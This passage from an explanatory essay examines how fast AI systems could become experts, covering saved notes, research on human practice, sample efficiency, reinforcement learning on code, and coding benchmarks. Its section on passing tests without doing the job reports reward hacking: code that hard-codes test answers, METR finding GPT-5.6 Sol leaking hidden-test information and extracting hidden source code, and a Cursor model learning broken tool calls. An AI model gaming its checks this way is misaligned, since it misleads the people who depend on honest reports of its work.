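| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 | 700 | 730 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0 | 210 | 120 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | not tested | 2,000 | 6,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | not tested | 680 | 800 |

Fable 5 finished highest on the board games, but Sol improved about five times as much per dollar. Sol started lower, so it had more room to improve, and the figures also depend on what each company charges. An owner's choice would still depend on whether they wanted the best player or had a small budget.

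In NetHack, Sol got worse with experience while Opus 5.5 tripled its score. Each round used ten new games, which may have varied in difficulty from round to round, but all the models played the same ones, so difficulty alone can't explain why Opus 5.5 improved and Sol declined. NetHack games are long, much of the world is hidden from the player, and the models had no expert program to grade their moves. Any of these could explain why Sol's success at board games did not carry over. Each model made only one run, and a second might have gone differently.

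The saved files from one run show that what Fable 5 carried from game to game was largely a chess program it had written and repaired after particular losses. After a mistake that left its king under attack, it added a search for ways out of check. When it failed to win an endgame in which it was ahead, it gave the program more time to search endgames. Opus 5.5 did something similar in NetHack. After its character died while trying to pray through raw keystrokes, it made a rule to pray only through a controller program it had written, and in a later game the prayer worked.

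Some models failed because they did not use the files they had saved. GPT-5.6 Luna used none of its files at about 98% of the chess moves where one was relevant, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro used none at about 87%. For Fable 5, Sol, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, the figure was between 2% and 6%. GPT-5.5 repeatedly saved instructions to load its move-picking program immediately, but in one run it still spent its first steps listing and reading files. In hard chess, it used its files at nearly every relevant move for several rounds and then at fewer than half, although the files had not changed.

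The diligent models made fewer mistakes than the others, about 0.16 per relevant move against 0.38, but they made 83% to 99% of those mistakes while using a relevant file. Either the file didn't fit the position or the model applied it badly, and it is unclear from the study which. Using the files more did not guarantee better play. In Go, Opus 4.8 went from using its files successfully at around 60% of relevant moves to 93%, while its score fell from 40% to between 10% and 25%. Opus 5 had improved a great deal at Go, but its score dropped sharply after it made an error in one of its tools in the last revision.

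Singh and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the effect of experience from that of extra computing. A model with the same amount of computing and no games to study might also have written a decent chess program. The experiment shows that frozen models can improve at a task over many sessions, but without that comparison it doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from practice.

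### Office and computer work

Saved procedures also help with office tasks, especially tasks that another agent has already done. Chalef and colleagues tested a service that writes such procedures and is sold by their employer, Zep. A strong model, Claude Opus 5.5, attempted bank customer-service tasks, programming tasks across everyday apps, and administrative tasks under written company policies. The service turned the model's confirmed successes into written skills, and three weaker models then did the same tasks with and without them.

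The skills raised the pass rate in all 26 combinations of model, reasoning effort and test, by 4.5 to 18.8 percentage points. On the banking tasks, Claude Haiku 5.5's pass rate at medium effort rose from 21.1% to 36.6%. On the administrative tasks, all three models did better with the skills at their lowest reasoning effort than without them at their highest.

Most of the gain came from repetition. The weaker models gained 17.0 points on banking tasks that the strong model had passed in all four attempts, but only 0.6 points, indistinguishable from zero, on those it had never passed. Similar-looking procedures could also cause problems. In one group of tasks, some variants asked for songs that the user had "liked and downloaded" and others for songs "liked or downloaded". The service kept only one of these rules, and the resulting skill reduced performance in two of the model settings.

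The better evidence of transfer comes from ALFWorld, a text game of household chores, where the skills came from some games and were tested on others set in different rooms. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, improved from 42.8% to 75.4% using skills drawn from its own earlier runs. The gain was smaller, from 74.6% to 82.8%, when the prompt already included a worked example of the right kind of chore. Another research team had reported raising the same model's score from 62.9% to 76.6% by repeatedly retraining its weights. The two studies' starting points and set-ups differed too much to say which method is better, but the saved files were at least competitive with retraining.

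In the Zep study, a stronger model supplied most of the lessons. In *OSExpert* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, March 2026), agents taught themselves professional software by exploring it. Each agent worked through a program's menus and buttons systematically, restarting and replaying its steps to reach each new branch. It saved every procedure that worked, recorded those that repeatedly failed, and combined simple procedures into longer ones. The researchers then trained a small model on the results so that it could write a whole plan at once.

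The test covered 113 tasks in programs such as the image editor GIMP, the LibreOffice office suite and the data-visualization program Tableau. Existing agents succeeded on 0% to 10% of the tasks in each category. After exploration, success rose to between 25% and 37%, depending on the program and the kind of task. The models are old as of December 2026, and newer ones may do better with or without exploration.

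The trained agents took 27 to 44 seconds per task on average, close to the 11 to 48 seconds of human experts and far below the several minutes that many other agents needed. But these averages include failed tasks, and an agent gave up early on tasks it had recorded as beyond its ability. Without this early stopping, the average was 61 to 91 seconds. The agents also used techniques for precise mouse work that people had prepared. Without those techniques, success on such tasks fell from 28% to 14% in GIMP and from 26% to 10% in LibreOffice. Overall, the trained agents still failed about two tasks in three.

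### Whether lasting competence needs changing weights

Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, thinks that a system whose weights never change cannot acquire a professional's expertise. He and his former student Khurram Javed, who together founded Oak Lab to build continually learning agents, explain why in Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. They start from what they call the big world hypothesis, which says that the world is far more complex than any mind in it, if only because it contains many other minds. Any agent must therefore use rough approximations, and which ones are useful depends on the part of the world it is in. Its makers cannot prepare it for every part in advance, so it must keep learning wherever it ends up.

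The argument so far supports learning on the job, which notes might provide. Sutton goes further and says that a language model, which formed its concepts through changes to its weights, should be able to go on forming new ones in the same way. Javed gives the example of people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. They can't walk at first, but over two or three years they learn to do it by watching their feet. A card with "watch your feet" written on it would not replace those years of practice.

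The interviewers suggested keeping skills that everyone needs in the weights and what is particular to one user in the context. Javed agreed that context can help but insisted that the weights must still be able to change.

The experiments of 2026 support the interviewers' view more than Sutton and Javed allow. The small model in the study by O'Neill and colleagues used facts much better when it read them than after the usual training. Fable 5 nearly doubled its chess score with its weights frozen. Notes can even make up for the lack of some skills that are hard to put into words, because they can direct an agent to a tool. When the agents in *OSExpert* could not trace an object's outline by eye, they followed a saved procedure and called a program that finds outlines.

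Sutton and Javed, though, expect notes to fail when an agent needs a new way of seeing a subject, which none of these experiments required. A radiologist or an experienced trader recognizes patterns that they may be unable to describe, and there may be no tool that can recognize those patterns for them. No one in these studies kept an agent at one profession for months while its files accumulated, either. Chalef and colleagues cite a survey reporting that agents can get worse at choosing the right skill once an unsorted collection grows to tens or hundreds of skills.

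Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". He would give each weight its own learning speed and have the system learn those speeds, so that most weights would barely change with each new example. He would also keep adding new, randomly set units, because ordinary training uses up the variety the network began with. He and his colleagues have published a method for adding the units, called continual backprop. He and Javed have not yet combined the two ideas in a large model, but hope to within a couple of years.

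A compromise is to let an agent take notes during the day and train on them at night. *Learning through Discernment* mentions recent work in which a language model moves what it had in context into its weights during a period the researchers compare to sleep. An existing model could in principle learn this way, subject to the forgetting that O'Neill and colleagues measured. But Javed says that developers could not add his and Sutton's own method to a finished model and would have to train a new one from the beginning. If he is right that professions require this method, the time an AI needs to become an expert includes the time needed to build that new model.

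## How much practice a skill takes and how fast an AI could get it

Even a system that keeps everything it learns has to practice before it becomes an expert. How long that takes depends on how much practice the skill requires, how much the system can fit into a day, and how long it must wait to find out whether it did well. Psychologists have studied practice in people for decades, and their work suggests which professions give learners a good chance to improve.

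### What people gain from practice

Kaj Sotala's 2017 paper *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* reviews this research. According to his review, experts acquire mental representations, structures in the mind that let them recognize a situation and know what to expect and what to do. An expert usually sees the right move at once, while a novice has to reason through the options without knowing which details matter, and often does badly.

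The psychologist Gary Klein described a fire lieutenant whose crew was spraying water on a kitchen fire in a one-story house. The water had little effect, the room was too hot for such a small fire, and it was oddly quiet. The lieutenant felt something was wrong and ordered everyone out. As soon as they left, the floor collapsed into a burning basement he hadn't known was there. At first he attributed the decision to extrasensory perception. He worked out only in a later interview how the fire had differed from what he expected.

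People build such expectations by trying something, seeing what happens and adjusting. *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice* (Ericsson and Harwell, 2019) describes the process for a music student. A teacher chooses something the student can improve before the next lesson and a way to practice it. The student imagines the intended sound, plays, hears how the result differs and tries again. K. Anders Ericsson, who led much of this research, called this *deliberate practice* and distinguished it from simply doing the activity, as when friends play tennis every weekend and never get better.

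### How many hours it takes

In a 1993 study, Ericsson and two colleagues compared three groups of violin students at a West Berlin academy. By age 20, the best had practiced for more than 10,000 hours on average, the good ones for about 7,800 and the least accomplished for about 4,600, as Macnamara et al. (2014) report in *Deliberate Practice and Performance*. A popular book turned the first figure into a rule that expertise takes 10,000 hours.

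Ericsson and Harwell reject the 10,000-hour rule. Ericsson estimates that winners of international piano competitions have practiced for around 25,000 hours. Narrow skills can take far less. *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* (Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald, 2020) describes a student in one of Ericsson's early experiments who went from remembering 7 random digits to 79 in a little over 200 hours. It also cites a survey of a Buenos Aires chess club, where masters reported practicing for between 3,016 and 23,608 hours before earning the title.

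Everyone in this debate agrees that people need practice to become experts, but they disagree about how much it explains why some people are better than others. Macnamara et al. combined 88 studies on this question. In the corrected figures that Hambrick and colleagues give, hours of practice explain 14% of the variation in performance overall. The share is 24% in games, 23% in music, 20% in sports, 5% in education and 1% in professions. The figure for professions is weak evidence because it comes from only seven results covering 321 people.

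Ericsson and Harwell object that many of the studies counted activities other than deliberate practice. When they kept only the studies that met their criteria, practice explained 29% of the variation, or 61% after a correction for unreliable measurement. Hambrick and colleagues point out that Ericsson had earlier rejected 87 of the 88 studies, including some he had cited as support.

Macnamara and Maitra (2019), in *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance*, repeated the violin study with 39 students in Cleveland. This time the interviewers did not know which group a student belonged to, and the students did not know there were groups. Hours of practice no longer matched the three levels of skill. The effect of practice was still substantial, but considerably smaller than in the 1993 study.

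For a forecast about AI, the spread among the chess masters matters more than who is right about the percentages. If people with similar skill can differ almost eightfold in the practice they needed, no single number of hours can describe what a profession requires. The 10,000-hour figure is also an average for young musicians whose teachers thought they might become international soloists, so an ordinary competent professional may need fewer.

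### Where experience does not produce expertise

Macnamara et al. also sorted activities by how predictable they are. In their original figures, practice explained 24% of the variation in performance for highly predictable activities such as running, 12% for moderately predictable ones such as fencing, and 4% for unpredictable ones such as handling an aircraft emergency.

The psychologist James Shanteau had found a similar pattern among professions in 1992. He listed those in which researchers agreed that experts perform well and those in which they agreed that experts perform badly. Sotala reproduces the list. In alphabetical order, it runs:

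| Experts perform well | Experts perform badly |
|---|---|
| Accountants | Astrologers |
| Astronomers | Behavioral researchers |
| Chess masters | Clinical psychologists |
| Grain inspectors | Counselors |
| Insurance analysts | Court judges |
| Livestock judges | Intelligence analysts |
| Mathematicians | Parole officers |
| Photo interpreters | Personnel selectors |
| Physicists | Polygraph judges |
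| Soil judges | Psychiatrists |
| Test pilots | Stockbrokers |
| Weather forecasters | Student admissions officers |

Prestige and years of training don't explain why experts in some fields, such as livestock judging, perform well while those in others, such as psychiatry, perform badly. Shanteau attributed the difference largely to feedback. A weather forecaster does the same task every day, uses the same criteria, and soon learns whether it rained. An intelligence analyst may get a different kind of question each time and never find out whether the answer was right.

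In 2009 Klein, who had studied experts with good intuition, wrote a paper with Daniel Kahneman, whose research tradition had documented how often experts are wrong. They agreed that intuition deserves trust under two conditions. The field must be regular enough that the signs an expert can observe have a stable relationship to what happens next. The expert must also have had a chance to learn these regularities through long practice with quick, clear feedback. They considered medicine and firefighting fairly regular, but saw almost no regularity in the future prices of individual stocks. Poker and warfare are regular but also uncertain. The best moves reliably improve the chances of winning, though a good poker player loses many hands.

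An AI could improve on the second condition. A parole officer may never hear what became of most of the people they released, but a system with access to court records could check every case. Better records won't help if the signs in a field have no stable relationship to the outcomes. The right-hand column probably mixes professions that lack feedback with professions that lack stable signs. Stockbrokers get plenty of feedback, since prices change every day, but the results are too noisy for them to learn much.

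### How much more practice a machine needs

AI systems have become experts at games by practicing an enormous amount. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess and became stronger than any person within hours, by playing about 40 million games against itself. Someone who played ten games a day for fifty years would play fewer than 200,000.

Two years later, the same company's AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the top rank in the strategy game StarCraft II. It first imitated 971,000 human games, or about 18 years of play, and then practiced against versions of itself for 44 days. The 2026 LessWrong post *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* estimates that those 44 days contained 13,300 years of play. People can become competitive at StarCraft with well under one year of play.

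The post argues that most comparisons of this kind are unfair because the machine, unlike the person, starts with almost no knowledge. It describes a 2018 experiment in which Dubey and colleagues disguised the objects in a simple video game so that players could no longer recognize ladders or monsters by sight. People took more than 20 minutes to finish the game with its main visual cues hidden, compared with less than two minutes for the original. Similar disguises hardly slowed a learning program on a smaller, related game, because the program had no prior knowledge of what such objects look like.

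The best-known example in this dispute is driving. A teenager learns to drive in a few dozen hours. According to the post, Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles on their own, and Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion miles with its supervised self-driving software. The post argues that the teenager has already spent nearly two decades learning how things move and how people behave, and that the driving lessons only add the last part.

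Patel (2026), in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, counts those earlier years and still finds that the companies needed 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data. A rough calculation supports this for Tesla but not for Waymo's road miles. Sixteen years contain about 93,000 waking hours. At 30 miles an hour, Tesla's total is about 330 million hours, or 3,600 times as many, while Waymo's is under 7 million, or about 70 times as many. Waymo's ratio would be higher if it included the billions of simulated miles also used to train its software. Both ratios count driving done after the software was already competent, and would be lower without it.

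The post also estimates that the signals from a twelve-year-old's eyes have carried about fifteen times as much information as the text used to train a leading model. But the volume of sensation can't be the main reason people learn quickly, because people born blind, or both deaf and blind, grow up just as intelligent as anyone else. Patel makes this objection, as does the AI researcher Steven Byrnes in a comment on the post.

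Size may explain part of the difference. Larger networks learn more from the same data, and the human brain has around 150 trillion connections. The computer in a Tesla has room for a network of roughly 32 billion weights, which makes it thousands of times smaller if one weight does the work of one connection. Patel replies that size can't close so large a gap, and bases this on a formula that DeepMind researchers published in 2022. It predicts a language model's error from the number of weights *N* and the amount of training data *D*:

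error = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

*E* is the error that no model can remove, and the researchers fitted the other constants to experiments. When a developer divides a computing budget well between size and data, the second and third terms are about equal. In an infinitely large model, the second term would be zero, so the third could double without raising the total error. Because β is about 0.3, that model could match the original with about ten times less data (2^(1/0.3)). This is far short of the factor of thousands that Patel is trying to explain. But the formula describes one family of models, and a different design might learn more from each example.

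Byrnes accepts that comparing driving lessons with Waymo's mileage is unfair. He thinks a better test would be to give any existing learning algorithm the equivalent of eighteen years in virtual worlds, with videos and books, and then let it drive for thirty hours. He says no existing algorithm would become a good driver this way, because otherwise somebody would have done it and saved Waymo and Tesla a great deal of trouble. The post's author agrees that some ideas are missing but thinks they are not very exotic, and that the computers in cars are too small in any case.

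One promising idea is to let an AI system practice in a model it has learned of its task. EfficientZero V2 learns a model of a game, then uses it to plan moves and learn more from past play. After about two hours of real play per game, it beat the human score in 15 of 26 Atari games. It failed completely at some others, such as *Private Eye*, where it scored 100 and people score about 70,000. One blogger estimates a 60% chance that a much larger version could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving.

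Byrnes objects that comparisons between machines and brains should count imagined practice, since AlphaZero would still have needed its 40 million games even if it had imagined most of them. That is reasonable when judging how well an algorithm learns. But the difference between imagined and real practice matters for how soon an AI could become an expert, because imagined games require only computing, which a company can buy more of, while real experience may be impossible to speed up.

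The AI in this question starts with human-level general skills, so it already has some equivalent of the teenager's sixteen years. The evidence on how much more practice it would need is mixed. GPT-6 Astra needed about half as many actions as the median successful person to finish the levels of ARC-AGI-3. Yet Patel observes that AI companies hire hundreds of experts to provide examples for each new skill, while a person doesn't need 100 professors to learn a new programming language. He adds that in reinforcement learning a model may attempt a problem hundreds or thousands of times where a student would do it once or twice.

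Developers have had cheap data and little reason to economize, as the post points out, so the amount they use doesn't show how little a model could manage with. Researchers have found, for example, that training on the same text up to four times works almost as well as using four times as much new text, but new text has usually been cheaper. An AI might therefore need less experience than a person for one skill and thousands of times more for another.

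### Speed, copies and waiting

A machine that needs more practice than a person can also get it faster. AlphaStar played for the equivalent of 13,300 years in 44 days by running many games at once on fast computers. It gathered experience about 110,000 times as fast as one person playing without sleep.

A car can gather driving data only at the speed of traffic, but a company can gather it from many cars at once. One motorist driving 12,000 miles a year would need more than 800,000 years to cover Tesla's 10 billion miles. Tesla can train one network on recordings from the whole fleet and then install it in every car. People can't combine their experience this way, since a driving instructor can describe a near miss to a student but can't pass on the reflexes.

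Copies of an AI that pool their experience could also learn from signs too faint for one person to notice. Suppose some detail in a loan application correctly predicts 51% of the time whether the borrower will repay, when guessing would be right 50% of the time. It takes about 10,000 cases to distinguish that difference from luck. A loan officer who handles ten applications each working day would need four years and perfect records, while a thousand copies of an AI working at the same rate would see that many applications in a day. But the copies would then have to wait years to learn who repaid, unless the bank had records of old loans.

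Copies of an AI help less when each step depends on the result of the last. A baker developing a new bread has to taste today's loaf before deciding what to change tomorrow. With enough ovens, the baker could bake loaves for every possible result at once. If each loaf could turn out only better or worse, one loaf would test the first change, two would test the changes that might follow, four the changes after those, and so on. Covering ten rounds in one day would take 1,023 loaves, so baking about a thousand times as many loaves a day would make the work only ten times as fast. If each loaf could turn out in ten ways, 1,023 loaves would cover only three rounds.

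A simple formula can put these effects together. It is an illustration, and nobody has measured its quantities for a real profession:

*T* = *Hk*/(*sc*) + *Rd*

*T* is the time the AI needs. *H* is the hours a person would practice, and *k* is how many times as much experience the AI needs as a person. *s* is how many times faster than a person each copy works, and *c* is the effective number of copies, which is lower than the actual number if copies repeat one another's experience. *R* is the number of rounds of feedback that must happen in sequence, and *d* is the wait for each round.

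Suppose a person needs 10,000 hours of practice to learn a skill and the AI needs 100 times as much, or a million hours. If a thousand copies each work ten times as fast as a person, they finish in 100 hours, or about four days. If the skill also takes 1,000 rounds of feedback, one after another, with a one-day wait for each, the waiting adds 2.7 years. The table shows how the total time changes when one of these numbers changes.

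| Change | Practice | Waiting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 days | 2.7 years | 2.7 years |
| Ten times as many copies | 10 hours | 2.7 years | 2.7 years |
| AI needs 10,000 times a person's experience | 1.1 years | 2.7 years | 3.9 years |
| One-minute wait for feedback | 4 days | 17 hours | 5 days |

In this example, having ten times as many copies makes almost no difference, while quicker feedback cuts the time needed from years to days. A programmer who can test code automatically is close to the last row, while a biologist who waits weeks for cells to grow is worse off than the first row.

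The example multiplies the hours of practice by 100 but leaves the number of rounds unchanged, which generously assumes that the AI learns as much as a person from each round of slow feedback. If the AI also needed 100 times as many rounds, it would wait 274 years. More computers can make up for inefficient practice, but they can't shorten the wait for feedback.

The time people take to master a profession also puts a rough upper limit on how long an AI would have to wait for feedback. If people take ten years, they can't have spent more than ten years waiting, and an AI that learned as much from each round of feedback wouldn't need to wait longer than they did. It would save whatever part of the ten years they spent on study, repetition and sleep.

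Simulation could reduce the waiting if it gave an AI realistic feedback sooner. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) doubts that this will work for most skills. People have left a huge record of finished code, but for most jobs only descriptions and advice. Reed compares learning from these to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Greater sample efficiency won't help where the relevant data don't exist. A simulation also has to be based on known facts, and how customers or opponents will respond may be unknown until they do.

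Reed gives the example of *Twilight Imperium*, a board game that takes about twelve hours. Reed spends weeks planning for each game, but the plan is useless within about five minutes. An AI that couldn't play against people might have the same trouble, however long it prepared.

Reed's argument is less convincing where recordings of the activity exist. In 2025 a program called Dreamer 4 learned to find diamonds in the video game *Minecraft*, a task that takes thousands of decisions in a row, without playing the game during training. It built a simulator from 2,500 hours of recorded play and practiced inside that. An AI might also be able to build a simulator from similarly detailed recordings of work in a hospital or factory, although patients are much harder to simulate than *Minecraft*.

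### Limits on prediction

Practice can't make unpredictable events predictable. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* quotes the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, who argued in 2016 that unpredictability limits intelligence. Small errors in what a forecaster knows grow as the forecast reaches further ahead, until the forecast is useless, and more computing power doesn't help. If errors doubled every two days, for example, measurements a thousand times more precise would extend a forecast by only about ten doublings, or twenty days. An AI far more capable than people might therefore be able to forecast only a little further ahead than they can.

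Sotala accepts that such limits exist but argues that they give no reason to think people are close to them. The evidence comes from a forecasting contest run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, in which volunteers estimated the chances of events such as a North Korean missile launch. Tetlock scored them on a scale where 0 is perfect and random guessing scores 0.5. After a year, the best volunteers, known as superforecasters, scored 0.25 and the others 0.37. After the second year, the superforecasters scored 0.07, though the questions had changed, so greater skill may not explain the whole improvement. They were also more accurate about events 300 days away than the others were about events 100 days away.

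Most of the superforecasters had no special knowledge of the subjects. They broke each question into smaller ones and looked up what they didn't know. Sotala suggests that an AI could do this with many lines of research at once. The superforecasters reportedly also beat professional intelligence analysts who had access to secret information, although this claim comes from one unnamed participant in the project. Intelligence analysts are in the right-hand column of Shanteau's list, so that column's poor record seems to come at least partly from a lack of feedback, which the contest provided.

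Lawrence's argument is stronger for longer-range forecasts. Forecasts of political events are fairly accurate up to about a year ahead, but their accuracy falls toward chance at three to five years. Kahneman and Klein asked how the twentieth century would have gone if the fertilized eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. It would surely have been very different, but nobody can say how, and there is no reason to think an AI could.

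Many professions don't require forecasts of that kind. A mathematician needs none, and an engineer can test a part before relying on it. In contests such as poker, a player only needs to judge the odds a little better than the opponents do. The limits Lawrence describes would not prevent an AI from becoming an expert in such work.

Even an AI with room to improve at forecasting could improve slowly, because a forecaster learns from a question only once the answer is known. If it practiced on new questions, it would have to wait for events, as people do. It could instead work through thousands of old questions in a day, as long as its training data ended before the events took place. Otherwise it might remember the answers and learn nothing about forecasting.

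## Software engineering, where results can be checked by machine

Programmers seldom wait long for feedback. Serious software usually comes with a *test suite*, a set of small programs that run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the right answers. Many suites finish in seconds, so a programmer whose code fails loses little time before changing it and testing again.

An AI system can practice on a copy of the software inside a *container*, an isolated environment that the developer deletes afterwards. As long as the isolation holds, a bad attempt harms nobody, and a developer can run thousands of containers at once. Practice tasks can come from the millions of software projects on public websites. These projects include a full history of their changes, so a developer can undo an old fix, keep the tests that came with it, and have the model make the fix again.

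### One round of reinforcement learning

Suppose a program that calculates loan payments crashes whenever a loan begins on February 29. The developer gives the model the program, a description of the fault, and tools to read and edit files and run commands. The model cannot see the tests that will be used to score its repair.

The model makes, say, eight attempts, which differ because it chooses each word partly at random. In one it finds the faulty line and handles leap years properly, while in another it stops the crash but leaves code that charges the customer for the wrong number of days. A program runs the hidden tests on each result and records 1 if they all pass and 0 if any fails.

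If two of the eight attempts pass, the average score is 0.25. A common method, which the Chinese company DeepSeek published in 2024, compares each attempt with this average. Each passing attempt gets +0.75 and each failing one gets −0.25. Leaving out some refinements, the weights then change by

*η* × the sum over all attempts of (score − average score) × ∇ log *p*(attempt)

Here *p*(attempt) is the probability that the model produces that attempt, and ∇ log *p* is the direction to move the weights to raise that probability fastest. *η* is a small number that keeps each step short. After the update, the model is slightly more likely to work as it did in the two good attempts and slightly less likely to work as it did in the other six. The developer repeats this over many thousands of tasks.

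The score is a crude signal because every step in an attempt shares it. If the model read three irrelevant files before finding the fault, the update makes reading them more likely too. Only repetition over many tasks separates the useful steps from the useless ones, which is one reason models need so many attempts. During an attempt, though, the model can run the project's visible tests and read the error messages, as a programmer would.

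The method also needs tasks that the model can sometimes do. If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average and the weights don't change. A model that succeeds once in a hundred tries will succeed at least once in eight attempts only about 8% of the time. An AI with the general skills of a capable adult would have an advantage, since it could read the manual and solve some beginners' problems from the start.

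### Passing tests without doing the job

A test suite checks only what somebody thought to check, so a poor repair to the loan program could pass every test and score 1, just as a good one would. It might add a new date calculator when the program already had one, leaving later programmers to maintain both. Or it might fix the fault for car loans but leave the same fault in the code for mortgages.

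A model can also learn to score well without fixing the code. The crudest way is to write code that recognizes the test inputs and returns the expected answers. METR (2026) found more elaborate methods in June when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release. On one task, the model's trial submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected such cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness, and its estimate of the model's ability depended heavily on how it counted those attempts. A developer that accidentally rewards cheating may train a model to get better at it, as Cursor found when its Composer model learned to make broken tool calls.

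Good design is also hard to score because nobody can be sure that code is easy to maintain until someone has to change it, which may be a year later. Feedback on design is therefore almost as slow as feedback in other professions. An AI developer could speed it up by having a model make twenty changes in a row to its own code and scoring the last few, but the developer would have to guess what changes real customers would ask for.

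### How scores rose and one benchmark wore out

SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024, was the standard measure of progress for about two years. It contains 500 real bugs from public Python projects. A model gets the bug report and the project's code from before the fix. It passes if its change makes the relevant tests succeed without breaking others that already worked. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 33% when the test came out, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored 81% in November 2025.

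In February 2026 OpenAI said that the benchmark had lost its value. It had audited problems that models often failed, and found that more than half had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. One test required a function name that wasn't in the problem description. Models had also seen some of the problems in training, as the research group Epoch AI explains in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), so a high score could come partly from memory.

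### Time horizons

METR's measure of progress is not a percentage. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed people with relevant expertise on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's *time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. The researchers estimate it by fitting a curve to each model's successes and failures:

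chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's time horizon, and β controls how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, that chance is one half. The formula doesn't include the model's own working time, which may be only a few minutes for a task that takes a person five hours.

The table shows how the figure has risen. METR has changed its set of tasks over that time, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

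| Model | Released | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 50 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | nearly 2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week |

The last figure comes from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Between 2019 and early 2025, it doubled about every seven months.

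Progress in 2026 surprised even people who follow these figures closely. In January the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with about a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40. By March, Cotra thought this forecast was much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). In November METR reported a horizon of about 40 hours, the length of a working week.

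The recent values are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra explains that METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long they would take a person. In January, METR (2026) acknowledged that even its revised set had relatively few tasks that were too hard for the newest models. The November update added much longer tasks, but METR estimated how long those would take too.

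A company also can't hand a week's work to a model with a one-week time horizon and leave it unchecked, because the model fails at half of such tasks. In the 2025 study, the tasks that models completed 80% of the time were about one-fifth as long as those they completed half the time. If that ratio still holds, GPT-6 Astra is 80% reliable on tasks of about one working day. One objection in Transformer's *Against the METR graph* is that the tasks are unrealistic. Most have clear instructions and an answer that a program can check, so the trend describes the kind of work that models practice most.

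The best models now often outperform specialists on software tasks whose results a machine can check. FrontierCS 2, a test from the University of California, Berkeley, starts from 48 published computer science papers. The researchers delete the code for each paper's main contribution and give an agent five hours, without internet access, to write a better replacement. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded on 28 of them.

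### Whether a maintainer would accept the change

The same model does less well when people set the standard for the code. Anyone may read an open-source project's code and propose changes, but a *maintainer* decides which changes to merge into the official version. In June 2026 the coding company Cognition published FrontierCode, a benchmark that measures whether a maintainer would merge a model's work. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the benchmark wrongly accepted bad solutions 81% less often than SWE-Bench Pro, another widely used test.

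Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) made the test harder. More than 20 maintainers wrote tasks based on their own projects and spent over 40 hours on each task. They also wrote the grading criteria, some of which are blocking. A solution that fails any blocking criterion gets zero, and the others get a weighted score based on which criteria they meet.

FrontierCode's instructions are deliberately incomplete. Cognition contrasts them with those for a Terminal-Bench 4.0 task, which specify exactly which functions to write, which features to leave out and how many times faster the result must be. A FrontierCode task may describe a fault in one part of a program when the same fault exists in a related part. A careful programmer would look for the second fault and fix both. Cognition calls this thoroughness, and counts only requirements that an agent could work out from the instructions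 and existing code. Other criteria include reusing the project's existing code and writing tests that would catch real errors.

The table compares some October scores with those on the previous version, FrontierCode 1.1, with each model at its best level of reasoning effort.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
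| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

Kimi K3 was about ten points behind Opus 5.5 on the older version and is 28 points behind on the newer one. Models that seem similar on smaller tasks judged by a lower standard can evidently differ a great deal in how well they do larger tasks with unstated requirements.

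In November Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0, the best result in Anthropic's comparison in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A solution that fails a blocking criterion gets zero and no solution can get more than 100%, so at least 49.1% of its solutions must have cleared every blocking criterion. The true share is probably somewhat higher, but a maintainer would still have to send back a large share of its changes.

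Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, and has a commercial interest in what people think such agents can do. Epoch AI, which reviews other organizations' benchmarks, marks the older version "Not enough info" on its page *FrontierCode 1.1*. But the method directly addresses the main weakness of SWE-bench Verified, because people who know each project decide what counts as a good change.

### Proofs about programs

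Testing can't cover every case. A function that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible pairs of inputs, far more than any computer could try. *Formal verification* replaces testing with a mathematical proof that the program has some property for all inputs. A small program called a proof checker confirms each step. A model can't pass by guessing which inputs will be tested, because the proof covers all of them, and the checker's result can serve as a score in reinforcement learning.

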